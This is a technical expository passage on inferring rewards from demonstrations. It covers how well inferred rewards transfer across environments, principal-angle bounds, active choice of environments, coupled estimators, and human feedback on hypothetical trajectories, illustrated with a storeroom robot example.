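The result requires exact knowledge of both policies, and both demonstrators must visit every state, so it does not apply to a storeroom whose door was shut in both environments.

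### An inferred reward with the wrong sign

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a small example to show that the condition can hold and still be of little use. Their task has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Suppose a method infers the opposite reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

In the first environment, the next state is 0 with a probability of 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 25%, but taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. In the third, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 moves it to state 1 permanently. The table shows how often an entropy-regularized agent takes action 0 in state 0 when β is 0.01.

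| Environment | With the true reward | With the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| First (demonstrations) | 50% | 50% |
| Second (demonstrations) | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Third (target) | 21% | 96% |

In the first environment, actions have no consequences, so both rewards lead to the same random behaviour. In the second, they have almost none. Both demonstrators are therefore optimal or nearly optimal under a reward that has everything backwards. In the third environment, an agent that starts in state 0 can get a score of 15.5, including the entropy bonus, but the agent with the inferred reward gets only 5.9. Half the episodes start in state 1, where there is nothing to lose, so the average regret is about 4.81. (The paper's formula for the third environment appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a regret of about 1.1, while the version described here reproduces the reported 4.81.)

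The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but it tests only whether the two environments differ in the right way, not how much they differ. An observer who knew that the second demonstrator took action 0 exactly 49.8% of the time could rule out the reversed reward. In practice, the observer has to estimate that percentage from recordings, and distinguishing 49.8% from 50.2% with 95% confidence takes roughly 130,000 choices in state 0.

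### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the difference with *principal angles*. The reward changes that a demonstrator's behaviour leaves undetermined form a subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. Principal angles measure the tilt between two such subspaces. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant changes. The second is the smallest angle between the subspaces once the constant changes are excluded, and the rank condition holds exactly when this angle is above zero.

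In the two-state example, the second angle between the demonstrators' environments is about 0.4 degrees when β is 0.01, and 36 degrees when β is 0.75, its largest possible value. The third environment is at 49 degrees to the first. The true and reversed rewards differ along the direction that the first environment leaves undetermined. This direction is close to the one the second environment leaves undetermined but far from the third's, so the error affects behaviour in the third environment.

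Their first transfer theorem is about two demonstrators with the same true reward. Suppose that each is within ε of optimal under the inferred reward. The regret from planning with that reward, under any dynamics at all, is then at most

ε / (c × sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second principal angle and c is a constant that depends on the task. A larger angle gives a stronger guarantee. In the example, the guarantee with β = 0.75 is about 9,000 times as strong as with β = 0.01, other things being equal.

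The second theorem needs only one demonstrator, but it applies only to target environments similar to the demonstrator's. It bounds the regret by a constant times the larger of two terms. The first depends on how well the inferred reward explains the demonstrations, and the second depends on the *largest* principal angle between the two environments. More data from the demonstrator's environment can reduce only the first term.

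Both theorems are worst-case results with very large constants. For the two-state example, the general formula for entropy-regularized demonstrators multiplies ε by almost 10^18 before dividing by sin²(θ/2). The theorems are more useful for choosing which environments to combine than for calculating a safe amount of data.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this guidance in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind increased the second angle, made the inferred reward more accurate, and reduced regret in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with the actions' effects rearranged.

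### Which environment is most informative

A designer who can rearrange the environment must decide where to record the next demonstration. In the storeroom example, suppose that only the storeroom's reward is unknown. A demonstration with the door shut provides no information about that reward, but with the door open, an entropy-regularized demonstrator enters the storeroom with some probability p. Each run then provides information proportional to p(1 − p), so a demonstrator who is nearly certain to enter, or nearly certain to stay out, provides little information about how strong the preference is.

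With both routes open, the true returns are 7 and 0, so p is about 0.0009. If the designer blocks the corridor and lets the robot stand still for a return of 0, the storeroom route has the same return as standing still, and p is one half. Estimating the storeroom's reward with a standard error of 0.5 then takes 16 runs, compared with about 4,400 when both routes are open. However, the robot breaks more stock in the shorter experiment, because it makes about eight trips through the storeroom, compared with about four in the longer one.

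But this comparison depends on the reward the designer is trying to find. A designer who believed the mistaken −1 would expect p to be 0.88 with both routes open and 0.9999 with the corridor blocked. The first arrangement would seem about 850 times as informative as the second, but the second is actually about 275 times as informative as the first.

Villin and colleagues deal with this problem in two phases. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the designer has a fixed list of training environments. During the *warm-up*, it records demonstrations in each environment in turn, without relying on any estimate of the reward. Once the estimate is accurate enough to predict which environments are informative, the active phase begins:

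1. For each environment, the method predicts how much the demonstrator's behaviour there would change if the weights changed slightly in any given direction. This is the information that the environment provides.
2. It divides this by the information already collected in the same direction, and records the highest ratio for each environment.
3. It requests the next demonstration in the environment with the highest ratio and then fits the weights again.

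Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the regret in each environment is at most that environment's ratio times a factor that is the same for all environments. The environment where the inferred reward could do worst is therefore also the one to record next.

Their first main theorem is that the worst regret across the training environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and grows with the number of independent directions in the reward that the environments reveal. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up, but not this rate. Taking environments in turn throughout has a weaker guarantee. For example, if 99 of 100 environments reveal the same thing, 99% of the demonstrations go to environments that largely repeat each other.

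The second theorem covers target environments that are not on the list. In addition to the shrinking error, it includes a bias from directions in the reward that affect behaviour in the target but that no training environment reveals. If the storeroom door is shut in every training environment, for example, this bias remains. Only adding a suitable environment to the list removes it. The bias is multiplied by a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, so the theorem does not guarantee that the remaining loss is small.

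### What unsolvable mazes reveal

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 states, three goals and randomly placed walls. Each goal's reward was a random number between 0 and 1 and was the same in every maze of a set. Without the warm-up, the method needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that taking mazes in turn reached with 100. The two-phase version matched the version without the warm-up after about 60 demonstrations.

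The method often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, an entropy-regularized demonstrator takes every action equally often, which shows that all the states it can reach are worth the same. In a maze with an accessible goal, the demonstrator would spend much of its time there and provide less evidence about the other states. Blocking the storeroom robot's corridor works similarly, by removing the option that would otherwise dominate the demonstrator's choices.

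A person might not behave like this. Someone who sees that every goal is out of reach may stop, and the method could wrongly infer that they prefer the place where they stopped. Villin and colleagues analyse a milder version of the problem, in which the demonstrator is either more random or less random than the method assumes. This mismatch adds a loss that grows with the square of its relative size, and more demonstrations cannot remove that loss.

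Nobody can also calculate how long the warm-up needs to be without knowing the true reward. The bound that can be calculated is very loose, so the experiments used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up. Skipping it worked better in the mazes, although the theorems do not cover that version. In the comparison with cloning, after training on the unevenly varied set, the worst regret across 1,000 unseen environments (multiplied by 100) was also lower without the warm-up, at 12.63 compared with 13.63. An earlier method for choosing environments scored 16.52.

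Active selection helped little when the environments were all about equally different, because the method selected them almost in turn. When the differences were uneven, it concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on the most unusual environment.

All of this requires known dynamics, environments that the designer can change, and an expert who will work in each one. If the expert is available only once, a variant can choose the whole sequence of environments in advance, but its guarantee is weaker. The list of features must also include whatever makes the storeroom harmful. So far, the tests cover only small environments where the planner can compute optimal policies directly.

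### Adding transitions from the target environment

Sometimes the expert cannot visit the target environment, but recordings of other behaviour there are available. For example, a hospital may have records of how patients responded to treatment, but not of whether the doctors' choices were good. Hao and colleagues use transitions recorded in this way to reduce the sampling error in reward transfer.

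The *coupled* estimator solves the source and target equations together, whereas the usual two-stage method fits the reward first and then plans with it. To first order, the joint solution calculates how the source's fitting error would distort the reward and subtracts that distortion from the target equation. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment still affect the result.

They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 possible treatments. The target differed from the source in how patients responded, the discount factor and how random the policy was. They used 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. The table shows averages for the least random target policy they tested.

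| Measure | Two-stage | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the values of states | 83.38 | 6.74 |
| Squared error in the values of actions, weighted by the target data | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The error in state values fell by 92%, but regret fell by less than 2%. Both methods chose similar treatments, and most of the two-stage method's error was in predicting how well those treatments would work. Better predictions can still be useful, for example in deciding whether to use a policy at all. But the result is weak evidence that coupling leads to better decisions.

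A method can also estimate state values accurately but the reward poorly. A variant that started from the two-stage solution and corrected it had a similarly low error in state values (6.42), but its squared error in the reward was 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the two-stage method.

Coupling cannot determine rewards that the demonstrations leave undetermined. The target recordings contain no rewards, and the behaviour in them need not have been good. They could show that the storeroom leads to the goal, but not what reward or penalty comes with going through it. The method also needs a correct normalization, such as a known reward for giving no treatment, and its guarantee requires source data that cover the states and actions the target policy will use. The source data do not meet this requirement if the storeroom door was shut when they were collected.

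### Asking about hypothetical states

People can often judge a situation without it having to happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called ReQueST, which learns a model of the environment from recorded trajectories and uses it to generate hypothetical ones. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST then trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels and generates new trajectories for the person to label.

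The method looks for four kinds of trajectory, which would differ in how easily they exposed the storeroom error:

- **High predicted reward:** The storeroom route has the highest predicted return, so this search would find it at once.
- **Disagreement between the reward models:** This would miss the storeroom if all the models gave it the same default reward.
- **Low predicted reward:** This is meant to find examples of unsafe behaviour, but the mistaken reward makes the storeroom look harmless.
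- **Novelty:** This would find the storeroom if it looked different from everything the person had already labelled.

The label alone may not be enough, because the designer sets in advance how much reward each label stands for. If "unsafe" stood for −2, the storeroom route would appear to return 8, and the robot would still prefer it to the corridor.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a task much like the storeroom, in which an agent had to reach a goal region without entering a trap. During training the agent started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely went near it, but in the test it started close to the trap. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on trajectories from the training environment. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

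Success depended on asking about trajectories that were impossible under the learned dynamics, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that realistic trajectories would not reach the trap. In a driving game, where training and test conditions were alike, questions about realistic trajectories worked best. A shut storeroom is like the trap task, because no realistic trajectory enters it. A program answered the questions in all these tests, so the tests did not show whether people could make sense of impossible trajectories.

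Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying to avoid hazards such as a cliff edge, and the team trained a simulator on the recordings. Contractors then spent only 10 more hours judging simulated clips, drawing a curve for each clip to show how good each moment was.

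In the cliff task, training caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the falls that did occur were the contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy under them would have been to stand beside one forever. The experimenters had to add a hand-written bonus for eating the apple.

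*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that avoids the long cycle of questions and retraining. A person drives a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes, including off the road and into obstacles, then compares pairs of clips from these drives and gives a reason for each preference. In tests with real users, this took much less computation than generating the clips automatically and could also improve the agent's driving.

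The reasons affect how strongly the reward model separates two clips. With typical settings, an ordinary preference trains the model to predict that the person would choose the better clip 75% of the time, while a preference given for safety reasons raises this to 100%. In the storeroom example, an ordinary preference for the corridor would put the storeroom route's return about 1.1 below the corridor's 7, which makes the storeroom's reward −4.1. That is low enough to keep the robot out of the storeroom in this building, but not in the one with the five-cell corridor. A safety preference would keep pushing the storeroom's reward down as long as training continued. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could make the agent significantly safer, sometimes at the expense of performance or of another kind of safety.

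People can judge only what the simulator shows them. A simulator trained on recordings made while the storeroom door was shut has no examples of a robot knocking over stock, so it might show the robot crossing an empty floor. Someone who knew the building could still object, but a contractor hired to label clips would probably mark the route as good and confirm the reward error.
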